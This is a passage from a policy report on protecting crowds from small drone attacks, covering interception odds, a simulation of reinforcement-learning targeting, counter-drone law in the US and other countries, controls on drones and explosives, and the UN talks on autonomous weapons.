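| **1** | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| **5** | 0.5 | 41% | 5% |
| **10** | 1 | 65% | 10% |
| **20** | 2 | 88% | 18% |
| **50** | 5 | 99.5% | 39% |

These percentages assume that the defence's failures are independent, meaning that stopping or missing one drone doesn't change its chances against the others. This is often unrealistic, because one cause can produce many failures. Suppose the equipment stops every drone nine times out of ten and none the tenth time, perhaps because of a software fault. One drone in ten still gets through on average, but the chance that any get through is only 10 per cent, and when that happens, all ten do. If the failures were independent, the chance of all ten getting through would be one in ten billion.

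Real defences probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Using several methods helps most if they fail for different reasons. For instance, a jammer and a net are less likely to both fail against the same drone than two jammers are.

The calculation also assumes that the defence has time to try to stop every drone. In the example at the start, the police had 20 seconds and needed five for each attempt, so one weapon that stops one drone at a time would allow four attempts. A fifth drone would saturate the defence, and if ten arrived together, at least six would get through even if every attempt succeeded. Adding a second weapon or detecting the drones 400 metres further away would allow eight attempts. Jammers and microwaves can affect several drones at once, so they are harder to saturate, but they also affect more of the people and equipment nearby.

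### Which drones should defenders stop first?

A defence that cannot stop every drone has to choose which to attack first. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) simulated this problem with 50 attacking drones, four defensive weapons and three protected zones of different value. The drones varied in speed, size and explosive power. The defence could see only roughly where each drone was and sometimes misjudged its explosive power. The weapons needed time to turn towards a target and half a second to recharge after each shot.

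Palmas compared two main ways of choosing which drones to target. One was a fixed rule that gave priority to powerful drones close to valuable zones. The other was software trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with a penalty whenever a drone hit a protected zone. After the software had trained for 80 million steps, Palmas tested both methods against 500 simulated attacks.

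With the fixed rule, the drones did 52 per cent of the damage they would have done if all of them had reached their targets, compared with 41 per cent with the trained software. The software kept its weapons locked on a target 67 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent under the fixed rule, so it had more chances to fire.

Better choices reduced the damage by about a fifth, but there was still a great deal of damage. The drones started only about 100 metres from the nearest zone, so the defence had seconds to respond. Both methods might have done better with more warning.

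The simulation also leaves out much of what makes a crowd difficult to defend. All the drones are hostile and follow fixed paths, the defence's weapons can fire in any direction, and drones that are shot down hurt no one below. Over a real crowd, it might be best to shoot first at a drone that is still over empty ground, even if another is closer to its target. Palmas intends the software to advise a person who makes the final decision, but nobody could carefully review dozens of recommendations in a few seconds.

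### Finding the pilot

If officers reach a drone's pilot in time, they can order the pilot to land it, and nobody has to shoot it down. During the 2026 World Cup, the FBI seized 59 drones around stadiums and fan zones in Los Angeles. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *59 drones were seized by authorities in LA during World Cup* (2026), officials said that agents had located the pilots quickly, but the officials gave no times. The pilots received citations.

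Searching for the operator works well against careless hobbyists, who tend to stand nearby and cooperate. A search for an attacker would probably take too long to stop a first strike, though it might prevent a second. Officers have a better chance if they are already patrolling likely take-off points when the event begins.

### Overhead nets and shelter

Physical barriers work without anyone having to identify a drone or make a quick decision. Kharkiv, a Ukrainian city about 25 miles from the Russian border, has put up netting around many public areas to protect people from drones, according to PERF. A net can stay up for months and can catch small drones however they navigate, including several at once if they don't damage it.

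Netting is much less practical for a parade or a concert in a park. It takes time to install, needs strong supports and must not block the exits. A drone that explodes against a net may still injure people below, though usually fewer than if it had reached them. There is no good public count of the injuries Kharkiv's nets have prevented. Townsend-Drake suggests covers as a simple form of protection for stadiums.

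A solid building usually protects people better than a net. In October 2025, three Shahed drones hit a kindergarten in Kharkiv while 48 children were sheltering in the basement. All the children survived, but one other person died and nine were injured, PERF reports. The Shahed is far more destructive than a small drone, so the case is strong evidence that basements protect people. But the children were already inside when the drones struck. Ukrainian cities have air-raid warnings and shelters that are always open, while most crowds elsewhere have neither.

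### Should the crowd leave or stay?

A large crowd cannot leave in 50 seconds. British safety guidance for sports grounds allows up to eight minutes for spectators to get out. If a drone arrived during an evacuation, people might be packed together at the exits, so most people are usually safer staying where they are once a drone is on its way.

Evacuation makes more sense if the police learn of a threat before the event, or early enough to empty the venue slowly. They may also have to move people after an attack, but this can be dangerous if more drones are coming. Russia has struck the same place twice to hit rescuers, and Ukrainian police told PERF they try to wait until the sky is clear before going in. Waiting protects the rescuers but delays treatment for people who may be bleeding to death.

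A drone on the ground can also force a partial evacuation. Townsend-Drake advises planners to treat any hostile drone that lands as a possible bomb. Stewards would then have to clear the area around it and stop people picking it up or gathering to film it, without sending the rest of the crowd towards the same gate. Staff can practise this beforehand. Before the 2022 World Cup in Qatar, security teams held live exercises, with one side playing the attackers and the other defending the site with its existing equipment and procedures.

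## Who is allowed to stop a drone?

In the United States and many other countries, only certain officials may stop a drone in flight. Anyone else who jams it, takes over its controls or shoots it down may be committing a crime. Only four US federal departments had this power until December 2025, when the Safer Skies Act extended it to trained state and local police. By July 2026, only 61 state and local officers had completed the training. Owners of stadiums and power stations are still not allowed to stop a drone themselves.

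### Why stopping a drone can be a crime

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so someone who shoots one down may commit the same federal offence as someone who damages an airliner. Reading the signals between a drone and its controller can also count as wiretapping, and taking over the controls can count as computer hacking or aircraft piracy.

The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions to Counter Unmanned* (2026) and the statute, the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*.

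| Method | Laws it may break | Does the Safer Skies Act exempt certified police? |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading the drone's signals** | Wiretap Act and a related law on tracing communications | Yes |
| **Taking over its controls** | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act; ban on aircraft piracy | Yes |
| **Jamming its control link or satellite navigation** | Ban on interfering with satellites; Section 333 of the Communications Act | Yes for satellites; disputed for Section 333 |
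| **Damaging or destroying it** | Ban on destroying aircraft | Yes |

Cameras, radars and microphones can detect a drone without reading its communications, so anyone may use them without an exemption from these laws. A radar may still need a radio licence.

### How local police got the power

In 2018, Congress let the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security stop drones that threatened certain high-risk sites and events. The Departments of Defense and Energy had similar powers to protect military sites and some nuclear facilities. Local officers could take part only if the FBI deputised them to act under federal authority, according to HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority* (2026).

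The 2018 powers were temporary. Congress extended them eight times between September 2023 and March 2025, once for only five weeks, according to the dates in Donohue (2025), *Defending Against Drones*. Key parts then lapsed on 30 September 2025. The two departments could no longer jam or seize drones over sports events and other large gatherings, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Meeting the Homeland Drone Threat* explains.

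Some officials and lawmakers had wanted to test police powers on a small scale. An earlier government plan proposed a pilot programme, according to Security Magazine's *Federal plan outlines US counter-drone measures*. The House Transportation Committee's bill, the *Counter-UAS Authority Security, Safety, and Reauthorization Act*, also proposed one. Another bill, the U.S. Congress' *Counter Drone State and Local Defender Act*, proposed running police programmes through the FAA.

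Congress instead chose a nationwide scheme, the Safer Skies Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act renews the federal powers until September 2031 and gives local police theirs until the end of that year. The Justice Department and Homeland Security may now also stop a drone when necessary to "enforce the law" or "protect the public", even if it does not threaten a listed site.

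### What certified police may do

Certified officers may track a drone, warn its pilot, jam it, take control of it, seize it or destroy it. They may do so only if there is a credible threat to people, property, a large event, critical infrastructure or a prison. The Act overrides state and local laws that would otherwise forbid these actions.

The detailed requirements are in an interim Department of Justice rule, *28 CFR Part 124*, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Police could use the rule immediately, although the public had until 4 September to comment. Before an operation, a senior official must approve a plan that assesses the risks. The agency must also notify the federal government through an online portal.

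During the event, the certified operator decides whether to stop a drone. The operator must have a reason to think that this particular drone is dangerous now. Earlier illegal flights at the same place are not enough by themselves. The operator must choose the least disruptive method that would work, and must hold back if stopping the drone would endanger the public more than leaving it alone. A commander can order the operator not to act, but cannot order an attack on a drone that the operator thinks does not meet these requirements.

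An officer could apply this test in seconds to a drone diving at a crowd with something strapped underneath. Most cases will be less clear. The rule lists flying in restricted airspace as a possible sign of a threat, and one sign can be enough if it is strong. But thousands of careless hobbyists fly drones into restricted airspace every year, so two well-trained officers could reasonably disagree about whether the same drone is a threat.

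Officers must tell air traffic control within five minutes of activating equipment to stop a drone, and they have 48 hours to report what they did. An agency that knowingly acts without the required federal coordination can be fined up to $100,000 per violation.

### Too few training places

The rule creates two levels of certification. For detection and warning, officers take a free online course that lasts about an hour. To stop drones, they must also attend a two-week course at the FBI's National Counter-UAS Training Center in Huntsville, Alabama, and hold a drone pilot's certificate.

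The centre opened in November 2025. PERF reported that by May 2026 it was teaching its fourth class, with at most 16 students per class and priority for World Cup host cities. By 1 July, it had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, so most of those agencies had only one trained officer. That officer cannot work at every event, and under the rule an uncertified colleague may not operate the equipment, even under supervision.

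The government expects about 150 agencies to qualify to stop drones within two years, and about 1,500 to qualify to detect them. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, so fewer than 1 per cent would be able to stop a drone. At the pace of its first eight months, the centre would train about 180 officers in two years, or little more than one per agency that qualifies to stop drones. Full classes held back to back all year could train about 830, or five or six per agency.

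In October, 29 governors from both parties asked for more places at the centre and for regional courses (Walsh, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called the single site an unnecessary bottleneck (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026, *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*). The rule already lets the attorney general authorise other federal training sites without a new law. The main risk of expanding quickly is that standards might fall, although the FBI would still control the curriculum and issue the certificates.

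Certified agencies can also lend their teams to others, which could help a small town with a festival planned months ahead. It would do little against a sudden threat, because the team would have to be there already.

### Can local police legally jam a drone?

Jamming a drone may be illegal even for certified officers. Section 333 of the Communications Act forbids anyone from deliberately interfering with authorised radio communications. The Safer Skies Act lists the laws from which it exempts police, and Section 333 is not on the list.

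The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, tried to solve this problem on 2 July 2026, just before the Independence Day celebrations. Its staff decided that police who follow the new rule share the federal government's immunity from Section 333. They also allowed police to use the necessary frequencies, but only with equipment on an approved list. This permission lasts 180 days, until the end of December, unless the FCC renews it.

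In August, CTIA, which represents mobile phone companies, asked the FCC to reconsider. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), CTIA argues that the FCC cannot create an exemption that Congress left out, and that federal immunity protects only people acting as agents of the federal government, whereas local police now act independently. CTIA also wants a monitored pilot programme and a requirement to notify phone companies before jamming.

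CTIA's members have a commercial interest in keeping their networks free of interference, but its reading of the list of exempted laws is reasonable. The best counterargument is that the Act also expressly permits police to interfere with radio signals that control a drone. Congress is unlikely to have granted that power if it meant Section 333 to forbid its use. A court might therefore uphold the police's power to jam without accepting the FCC's theory of immunity.

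### What can stadium and infrastructure owners do?

A stadium or power company may watch for drones with cameras, radar and microphones, or hire a contractor to do so, but neither its staff nor the contractor may jam or destroy a drone. Police may not hire a company to jam or destroy drones either, because contractors may maintain the equipment but not operate it against a drone.

Owners therefore depend on the police. The FAA may also help somewhat, as it has proposed letting certain infrastructure sites request restrictions on drone flights overhead. Like other no-fly zones, these restrictions would not stop an attacker. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law wants owners to have more control over the airspace above their sites, but it also warns that their applications for restrictions could create a large database of weaknesses and security plans useful to attackers.

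The Safer Skies Act requires the attorney general to report by 18 December 2026 on whether police can fully protect critical infrastructure and, if they cannot, to recommend how to give its owners powers to stop drones. A power company's guards would be closer to a threatened substation than the police. But they might face less public scrutiny, and every additional operator of counter-drone equipment increases the risk of interference with aircraft and phones.

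### The Grand Forks exercise

On 13 October 2025, two weeks after the federal powers lapsed, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law ran a three-hour exercise in Grand Forks, North Dakota. Venable, the law firm behind the centre, hosted it. Officials from all levels of government took part, along with people from energy companies, other businesses and higher education.

The scenario was an attack on a fictitious town called Minor Spoon. Small commercial drones carrying explosives killed and wounded people leaving a university hockey game, while other groups blacked out the town and damaged a nearby air base. The organisers called these groups swarms, but it is unclear from their summary whether the drones communicated with one another.

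Participants formed four teams, representing the air base, the electricity company, the university and the city government. Only the air base team had legal authority to stop a drone. The teams responded first to vague warnings, then to the attack, and finally to its aftermath, when more attacks still seemed possible.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law concluded that, without good detection equipment, the teams could not tell whether a reported drone was real, let alone hostile. It also found that they had no record of normal air traffic to compare reports with and were confused about which detection methods were legal. It recommended including drones in ordinary emergency planning, since crowd control, medical care and clear public information matter after any kind of attack.

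The exercise is useful evidence of confusion over powers and responsibilities, but it cannot show how likely such an attack is or how well real defences would work. The organisers decided in advance that the drones would get through. Venable (2025) described the event as a way to start discussion, with no winners or losers. One sponsor, DroneShield, sells counter-drone equipment and stood to gain from a finding that cities need more of it.

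The legal findings also soon became outdated. The centre published its full report on 17 December, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Simulated drone swarm attack reveals gaps in C-UAS detection and mitigation* (2025), and Trump signed the Safer Skies Act the next day.

The centre held a larger exercise in Detroit in 2026, with more than 80 participants from the United States and Canada. The simulated attack on border crossings, substations and a motor race lasted just over seven minutes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Five Lessons from a Cross-Border Drone Attack Exercise* reports that detection was still the greatest weakness. Congress had by then given state and local officials the legal power to stop drones, but they complained that they could not get enough training. Differences between American and Canadian law added to the difficulty.

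### Britain, Germany, the European Union and Australia

Other governments have also widened their powers to stop drones, but they have given them to different people. In Britain, the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes deliberate interference with radio signals an offence. The Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 lets police order a pilot to land a drone if they suspect certain offences. It also extended senior officers' existing power to authorise interference with property or radio signals, so that it covers more drone offences. In January 2026, the government introduced an Armed Forces Bill that proposed letting military personnel stop drones that threaten defence sites.

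Germany's constitution restricts what the army may do at home. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because the state would be killing innocent passengers. The objection about passengers does not apply to an aircraft with nobody on board. In autumn 2025, after drone sightings closed Munich airport, the federal cabinet approved two bills. One gave the federal police clearer powers to jam or shoot down drones, and the other let the army use force against drones when state police need help.

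The European Union cannot simply give police the same powers everywhere, because its founding treaty leaves national security to each member state. Police powers to stop a drone may therefore change when it crosses a border inside the EU. The EU can pay for research, set common standards for equipment and help countries share information.

In Australia, radio law is one of the main obstacles to stopping a drone. The communications regulator generally bans jammers, but in 2022 it exempted police forces that use them against drones. Private security firms are not exempt, so an Australian stadium, like an American one, has to rely on the authorities to jam a drone.

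The American system gives individual operators unusual responsibility. They need federal certification and may refuse an order to act against a drone. This should reduce reckless use, but it also makes the system depend on the one school in Alabama that trains operators.

### Objections to wider powers

Laura Donohue, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate in May 2025 that the existing federal powers threatened freedom of speech. American courts generally protect the right to film public events and officials, including police at work. The government may restrict filming for other reasons, such as safety, but only if it does not restrict much more speech than necessary. Donohue argued that the 2018 law failed this test because it set no limits based on a drone's distance from a protected site, the direction it was flying or what it was doing.

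Her main example was Ferguson, Missouri, where people protested in 2014 after a police officer killed Michael Brown. The FAA closed 37 square miles of airspace at the request of police. The Associated Press later found that the purpose was to keep the news media from filming. With counter-drone equipment, police could enforce such a ban by disabling a journalist's camera drone.

Donohue exaggerated when she said the law essentially let the government target every drone in the country, since it required a credible threat to a protected site. In 2024, a federal appeals court also upheld drone restrictions in Texas, reasoning that flying over a prison or stadium is not in itself expression. But as Donohue pointed out, the Texas law contains detailed exceptions that the federal one lacks.

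The July 2026 rule answers some of Donohue's concerns about local police. They may not treat constitutionally protected activity as evidence of a threat, and must usually delete intercepted communications within 180 days. They also may not use their powers "solely" to disrupt a protest or other protected activity, but that wording leaves a gap because police can usually cite safety as well, as they did in Ferguson. The rule does not apply to federal agencies, whose powers the Safer Skies Act widened, so her objection to their powers is stronger than it was in 2025.

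Donohue also thought that people calling for wider local powers had overlooked the help already available for large events, prisons and infrastructure. But much of this help depended on federal teams, and when those teams' powers lapsed that autumn, local police had no authority of their own to take over.

A separate objection is that giving jammers to more police forces could increase interference with aircraft. The duty to tell air traffic control within five minutes offers limited protection, since an airliner on its final approach can fly about 20 kilometres in that time. Other requirements offer more protection. Police must coordinate with the FAA before operations that might affect aviation, and someone must track authorised aircraft nearby and be able to speak directly to the operator.

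The best-known mistakes so far, the false collision warnings near Reagan National Airport and the laser incidents in Texas, involved federal agencies. Restricting counter-drone powers to those agencies would not have prevented them, but better coordination might have. In November 2026, five federal departments agreed on a common process to evaluate and deploy counter-drone equipment without endangering aircraft, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026).

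## Can controls on drones, explosives and autonomous weapons prevent an attack?

Controls on drones mainly affect careless pilots who have no intention of attacking anyone. Controls on explosives are more likely to stop an attacker, because few people have a lawful reason to buy explosives and most known plotters struggled to get any. A treaty on autonomous weapons might limit how many armies buy and later lose. But governments have not agreed to negotiate one, and it would probably not cover piloted drones, which have caused most of the confirmed deaths.

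The table asks the same questions about each control that governments or companies have tried.

| Control | What it requires | Whom it would probably stop | Whom it would miss | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Registration and Remote ID** | Owners register, and drones broadcast their identity | Careless pilots who fear a fine | Anyone prepared to break the law | A small fee and some privacy |
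| **Built-in no-fly zones** | Software keeps drones out of listed places | Pilots who stray in by mistake | Pilots whose drones lack the software | Blocked flights, even for some pilots with permission |
| **Import limits** | Regulators approve no new foreign models | Hardly anyone at first | Anyone with an existing or domestic drone | Less choice and probably higher prices |
| **Checks on buyers** | Sellers keep records and question odd orders | Groups that buy often or in bulk | Someone who buys one ordinary drone | Paperwork, delay and some privacy |
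| **Explosives controls** | Buyers need licences, and sellers report suspicious orders | Plotters without skills or contacts | States and groups with military munitions | Licences and paperwork for farms, mines and laboratories |

### Registration and Remote ID

American hobbyists must register with the FAA if their drone weighs more than 250 grams, and anyone who flies for work must register regardless of the drone's weight. Most registered drones must also broadcast Remote ID, which helps the police find careless pilots.

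Drone registration rules work much like number plates on cars. Number plates encourage ordinary drivers to behave because the police can trace them, but a plate cannot stop anyone from driving into a crowd. Someone planning a massacre has little reason to worry about a fine for an unregistered drone.

Police may not be able to use Remote ID to find even a pilot who has merely been reckless. In January 2025, a drone hit a plane fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. The drone may not have been transmitting Remote ID, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, so the FBI had to rely on other "investigative means". Agents identified the pilot within a month and he agreed to plead guilty, but the collision had already put the plane out of action.

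In May 2017, a hobbyist called John Taylor persuaded a federal appeals court that the FAA had no power to require owners to register model aircraft, but Congress restored the requirement seven months later. In 2022, the same court rejected a drone retailer's argument that Remote ID amounted to surveillance without a warrant because it reveals the pilot's location. Registration and Remote ID are worth having because they discourage dangerous flying and help the police rule out harmless drones, but governments should not present them as a defence against terrorists.

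### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, began building no-fly zones into its software in 2013. The software compares the drone's position with a map, a method known as geofencing. It used to keep the drone out of the most sensitive areas. DJI started with airports and added other places in 2015 and 2016, after a drone crashed on the White House lawn.

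On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its American map with the FAA's and turned the no-fly zones into warnings. A pilot near an airport now gets an alert but can keep flying. DJI (2025) explained that official rules and Remote ID had developed since 2013, and that the operator should bear final responsibility. A year earlier, it had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries, including France and Germany. Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, warned that the change could matter a great deal for pilots who know little about airspace rules.

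The change probably made little difference to the risk of a planned attack. DJI describes the old system as a voluntary feature meant to prevent unintentional flights near places such as airports, prisons and government buildings. A street festival might not be in any of its zones, and other drones may not have the software.

The best reason to bring back the zones is that police would have fewer harmless drones to check. DJI did not state in its announcement how many flights the software used to block. Researchers could estimate the number by comparing countries, since DJI removed the zones in Belgium, France and Germany in January 2024, in Estonia and Finland in June 2024, and in the rest of the EU in January 2025. They would have to allow for better detection equipment and alarm about Russian drones, which both increased the number of reports.

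No-fly software also hinders people with permission to fly, such as firefighters or a film crew at an airport, who used to have to ask DJI to unlock the zone. A government could require every manufacturer to include the software, as at least one large drone-producing country already does, but mandatory zones would still be designed to prevent pilots' mistakes rather than attacks.

### Import limits

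In December 2025, the FCC added foreign-made drones and important components, such as motors and cameras, to its list of equipment that poses a risk to national security. According to the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division, the FCC can no longer approve new foreign models unless the Pentagon authorises them. Shops may still sell already approved models, including DJI's, and owners may still fly them. The Pentagon also gave a one-year exemption to drones and components on its approved "Blue List".

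These limits may reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but they do very little to prevent an attack. Americans have already registered more than a million drones, and American-made drones are just as dangerous to a crowd as Chinese ones. If prices rise, an attacker may need to buy only once, but farmers, surveyors and fire departments will pay more each time they replace a drone.

### Checks on people who buy drones and parts

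In 2022 and 2023, the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, asked governments how armed groups get drones. Their *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) includes answers from 21 states. Fourteen reported that groups had bought commercial drones or parts, or tried to. Eleven reported smuggling, ten reported that groups built or modified their own, and eight reported supplies from another state. Only five reported theft or loss from lawful owners, and four reported losses from military or police forces in the field.

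The survey supports the obvious point that drones come from shops more often than from arsenals, although it was voluntary, only three of the 21 states were European, and nobody checked the answers. Ten of the states required retailers to record sales by serial number.

Conflict Armament Research's own fieldwork shows how useful such records could be. Between 2016 and 2019, its investigators examined 28 quadcopters that Iraqi forces had recovered from Islamic State, and traced seven of them to distributors in the Middle East, Central Asia and South-East Asia. Two drones, which may have been among those seven, had gone to a company that sold for cash and kept no record of customers' names or serial numbers. The manufacturer's shipping papers described the drones it sent to that company as "digital cameras", which would have made it harder for customs officers to notice that drones were heading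 towards a war zone.

Records mostly help after an attack, when they may lead investigators to a supplier. Finding the supplier can prevent further attacks by an organisation that keeps buying drones, but it is much less useful against one person who buys a single quadcopter and uses it once.

Sellers can also look for orders that make no sense. Between 2014 and 2017, a network working for Islamic State bought drone parts through European companies, including one that supplied payment systems to restaurants. The same companies also bought large amounts of chemicals for making bombs. UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research argue that these orders together were a clear warning, though each might have looked harmless to the firm that filled it. Only someone who saw all the orders could have recognised the pattern, so sellers need an official body to report suspicions to.

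Customs officers can make similar checks. In May 2021, Philippine officials stopped an export of 117 boxes of small motors, supposedly for robots, and denied the export licence because the motors' specifications were higher than a civilian buyer would need. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among 42 countries, lists many sophisticated drone components whose export members should control. It is better suited to military-grade equipment than to the parts of an ordinary camera drone.

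A European aviation authority tried to buy the parts for a large drone online and concluded that the electric motor was the most important part to control. But many other products also use electric motors. Another state reported that a drone used in a cross-border attack on it contained no parts made for drones. Controls on parts can slow people down, but controls broad enough to cover everything that could be useful would also affect school robotics clubs and repair shops.

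Background checks on drone buyers would have the same problem. If a check wrongly rejected 1 per cent of a million owners, it would block 10,000 harmless people. Such a check might still have missed Tycen Proper, who had been buying guns before anyone called the police. If he bought them from licensed dealers, he had already passed a background check.

### Do controls on explosives do more?

Since 2003, buyers of explosives in the United States have needed a federal licence or permit, which involves a background check. The European Union bans the public from buying concentrated forms of certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives without a licence. Sellers there must report suspicious orders and significant thefts to the authorities within 24 hours.

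Reports of chemical purchases can stop an attack if the authorities act on them. In 2011, a chemical supplier in North Carolina became suspicious of an order from a student in Texas and alerted the FBI, which found that he was preparing a bomb. A court sentenced him to life in prison. In Norway, the security police received a customs list in December 2010 that included a purchase of chemicals by Anders Behring Breivik, but they did not investigate the purchase. Seven months later, he killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and another 69 in a shooting attack on Utøya.

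Controls on explosives are likely to do more to prevent an attack than controls on drones. Asking for explosives without a licence is immediately suspicious, whereas someone who wants a drone probably has a harmless use for it. Explosives controls also protect against bombs in bags and vehicles, so they can help even when a government does not know how an attacker plans to deliver a bomb. Even imperfect controls are useful, because an attacker who looks for an illegal supplier may find an undercover agent instead. In Nashville, the people who offered Skyler Philippi explosives worked for the FBI.

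The record of attacks is consistent with this argument. Small drones have caused mass casualties in Haiti and probably in Ukraine, where the attackers had state backing and ready access to munitions. They have not done so in countries at peace, where drones are just as easy to buy but explosives are much harder to get. This is weak evidence that the controls work, because countries at peace also have more effective police and fewer people trying to kill others.

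Explosive ingredients are harder to control than finished explosives because many have everyday uses in farming, industry and the home. Stricter limits would burden many lawful buyers, and small orders are harder to notice than large ones. The Queensland case suggests that even tight controls can fail. These controls also would not stop someone who wants a drone for scouting or to frighten a crowd towards gunmen. A plotter who cannot get explosives for a drone may carry out a massacre with a gun or a car instead.

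On balance, a government with limited money should put controls on explosives first. It would probably gain more from making sure someone follows up suspicious orders than from checking everyone who buys a drone.

### What the UN advises governments to do

The UN addresses drones and explosives together. In 2017, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2370, which calls on governments to cut off terrorists' supplies of weapons, including drones, drone parts and bomb components. The UN's *Technical guidelines to facilitate the implementation of Security Council resolution 2370 (2017)*, released in 2022, explain how governments might do this, including by checking borders and examining captured drones.

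In December 2023, the council's Counter-Terrorism Committee adopted the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles, which deal specifically with terrorist use of drones. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs described them as the first UN document of their kind in *The Security Council Counter-Terrorism Committee Adopts the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles* (2023), although the 2022 guidelines had already included a part on drones. According to Unmanned Airspace, the first of the four principles recommends laws that specify which authorities may detect and disable drones. The second encourages agencies to work together. This is sensible advice, and the confusion over powers in the Grand Forks exercise suggests that even rich countries need it.

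But the principles are not binding. UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research found no comprehensive, binding international agreement on armed groups' use of drones, and called this a notable gap. At a meeting in July 2026, a UN legal officer said governments still depend on a patchwork of aviation, criminal and security laws, according to *Addressing the Growing Threat of Terrorist Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) by CTED, the Counter-Terrorism Committee's expert staff.

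A binding agreement would not by itself keep weapons from armed groups. The Security Council banned all countries from arming Yemen's Houthi movement in 2015, but UN experts have repeatedly reported Iranian weapons reaching the group. In January 2023, Yemeni officials seized a shipment of 100 drone engines at the border. Such a ban gives officials a legal reason to stop a shipment, but they still have to find it.

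### The treaty talks in Geneva

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without a person intervening. Countries have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and mines. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on possible elements of an "instrument" but left its legal nature open, according to a United Nations transcript.

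The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty, and did not agree to do so. The expert group will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and countries will decide later whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

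The main positions were far apart:

- **Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama** led the push for a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported one or were open to negotiating it.
- **The United States** preferred voluntary rules.
- **Russia** argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and raised procedural objections.
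- **China** proposed in 2022 to ban some autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. Its definition includes the impossibility of switching the weapon off.

All 128 members of the convention have to agree, so any one can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this affected the last night of talks. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three they were gone. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the result a "non-committal process" that leaves Russia and the United States with a veto.

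Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". This is reasonable, since the experts now have to write a text rather than just discuss what one might contain. But the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026). The decision allows countries to spend two years on a text and then make it voluntary.

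Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for more talks on these weapons. Governments that wanted to ban antipersonnel mines gave up on the CCW and signed a separate treaty in 1997. A treaty made this way could be stronger, but Russia and the United States would probably not join.

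### Would a treaty keep autonomous weapons from armed groups?

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons argue that it would prevent mass production. If factories don't make these weapons by the million, armies cannot lose them, sell them or give them to militias. Stuart Russell, who made this case with *Slaughterbots*, accepts that the argument does not apply to attacks with only tens of weapons.

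Critics reply that a ban would restrain only countries that follow the rules, because terrorists don't obey treaties and can adapt civilian products. Experience with other weapons partly supports each side.

Antipersonnel mines are the best evidence for the supporters' claim. More than 50 countries once made them, but by the early 2020s only about a dozen still did or kept the option. Members of the 1997 treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, which can no longer be stolen. Recorded casualties from mines and leftover explosives fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. Clearance work was also responsible for much of that decline.

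Casualties later rose again, partly because armed groups in Syria, Afghanistan and elsewhere were making their own mines, which supports the critics. But more than 50 armed groups have signed a pledge not to use antipersonnel mines, which suggests that a ban can influence groups that want international respect. It would probably not influence Islamic State. Treaties can also lose members, as the mine treaty did when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left because they feared a Russian invasion.

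Blinding lasers are an even closer comparison, because governments banned them under the CCW in 1995, before any army had used them widely. No army has done so since, although it is hard to know how many would have wanted to. The ban may have prevented an arms race, but it did nothing to stop people misusing civilian lasers, which remain easy to buy. American pilots reported more than 12,000 incidents of people shining lasers at aircraft in 2024.

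The ban on chemical weapons goes further because it includes factory inspections. In 2023, inspectors confirmed that members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. The ban did not stop Islamic State from using chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria, though they killed far fewer people than its guns and bombs. Inspectors would find it harder to check a ban on autonomous drones, because a software update could turn a legal piloted drone into an illegal autonomous one without any change to its cameras or processors.

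The two sides are therefore mostly right about attacks of different sizes. A treaty could make an attack with thousands of purpose-built autonomous weapons less likely, because only industry could supply that many. It would do little to prevent an attack with ten adapted camera drones. Ordinary criminal law already forbids such an attack, and the treaty might not cover the drones if they had pilots or followed fixed routes.

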